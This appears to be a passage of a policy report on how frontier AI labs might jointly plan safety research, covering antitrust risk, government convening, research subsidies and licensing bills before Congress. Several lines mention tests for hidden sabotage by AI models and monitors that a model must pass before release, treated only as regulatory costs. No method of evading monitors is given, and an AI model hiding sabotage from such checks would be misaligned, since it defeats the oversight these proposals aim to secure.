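In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires those supervisors, and Karpf doubts voluntary monitoring would work. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the lab.

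The labs can reply that they are asking for limits on themselves. Amodei's proposed regulation targets frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt until they built comparable models. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators before any rival had to accept them. But Gomez's company would still face the rules just as it caught up with the leaders, so neither point fully addresses his objection.

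### Whether a research plan could keep rivals out

A non-binding plan is a poor tool for keeping competitors out. A company can ignore it without penalty, and a small lab could use it for free to decide what to work on.

A shared roadmap could do more harm if its targets later became compulsory. Suppose the leading labs chose a test for hidden sabotage that cost $6 million to run, and a regulator then made that test a condition of release. The labs that wrote the roadmap would have prepared for it, while a newcomer would have to pay for it all at once. The planners could reduce this danger by admitting smaller companies and developers of open models, and by publishing the reasons for each target.

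A regulator short of time might copy the roadmap's targets. This gives a lab a selfish reason to join, because a lab that stays away lets its rivals choose those targets.

A lab might also join hoping to prevent regulation. If taking part costs $1 million and a new law would cost the lab $1 billion, joining would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that law by 0.1 percentage points. President Trump already favours "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and companies could present a roadmap as proof that self-policing works. But this could easily backfire, because a roadmap full of red entries written by the labs' own experts would be a strong argument for stricter laws.

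### Bringing the labs together

A government could ask the labs to write a plan and host the meetings, at almost no cost. The White House has already told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. A similar request for a list of unsolved problems would probably succeed, especially since Trump's objection to a slowdown wouldn't apply.

An informal government request doesn't protect companies from antitrust law. The plaintiffs in the slowdown case stress that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the labs to act. By telling rivals to settle matters privately, the White House encouraged them to coordinate but didn't give them the legal protection a mandate would provide.

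It would be safer for officials to attend the meetings, as they did at the chipmakers' workshop in 1992, and to collect the sensitive forecasts themselves. CAISI, the government's testing institute, is an obvious candidate for this role. However, 李 reports that some people planning the labs' standards body doubt CAISI has the resources even for the testing that advanced models now require.

### Paying for the research

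A subsidy like the Defense Department's contribution to SEMATECH would matter less to an AI lab than it did to the chipmakers. Even $100 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, too little to persuade the company to reveal something valuable.

Public money would have more influence if it went to outsiders. Suppose a government promised universities and small companies $200 million a year for work on the problems in the roadmap. A lab that spent $1 million on taking part could help direct that $200 million towards problems that worried it. It could use the results without paying for them, and it would have a reason to describe its problems accurately, because a vague description would attract less useful work. A lab that stayed out would also benefit from the results but would have no say in which problems were chosen.

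Such grants would also reduce free-riding, because taxpayers would fund the work that each lab hoped another would do. The grants wouldn't help much with research that requires access to a lab's strongest models, unless the government made that access a condition of membership.

### Making safety a condition of sale

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that would organise evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

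- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three. Infocom describes an earlier stage of the proposal, under which independent evaluators would test new models, and says that OpenAI reportedly supported it.

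The structure they share covers testing and release, not joint research, but it could change a lab's reasons for planning research with others. Under a licensing requirement, an unsolved safety problem could keep a model off the market, much as a missing photoresist could delay a new generation of chips.

Suppose a new model would earn a lab $1 billion a month, and there is a 50 percent chance that the regulator will delay it for three months because no monitor is good enough. If shared research lowered that chance to 40 percent, the research would be worth $300 million to the lab. Auditors would also have steadier demand, because labs would need to pass their tests to sell anything.

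Licensing could also make labs more secretive. If only one lab had a monitor good enough to pass, it could sell its model while its rivals waited. If it took $500 million a month in business from them, a three-month lead would bring in $1.5 billion, far more than it would save by sharing research. Labs would have the strongest incentive to cooperate if none could meet the standard alone, or if the regulator required them to disclose the safety methods they had used to pass.

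None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, but most bills there need 60 votes and the president can veto them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Democrats also haven't settled who would lead the work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

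A proposed law can affect labs before Congress votes on it. A lab that expects licensing has a reason to help write common tests now, while it can still influence them. A lab that expects the bills to fail can put off the expense, and one that is unsure may prefer to wait until it knows what a regulator would demand.
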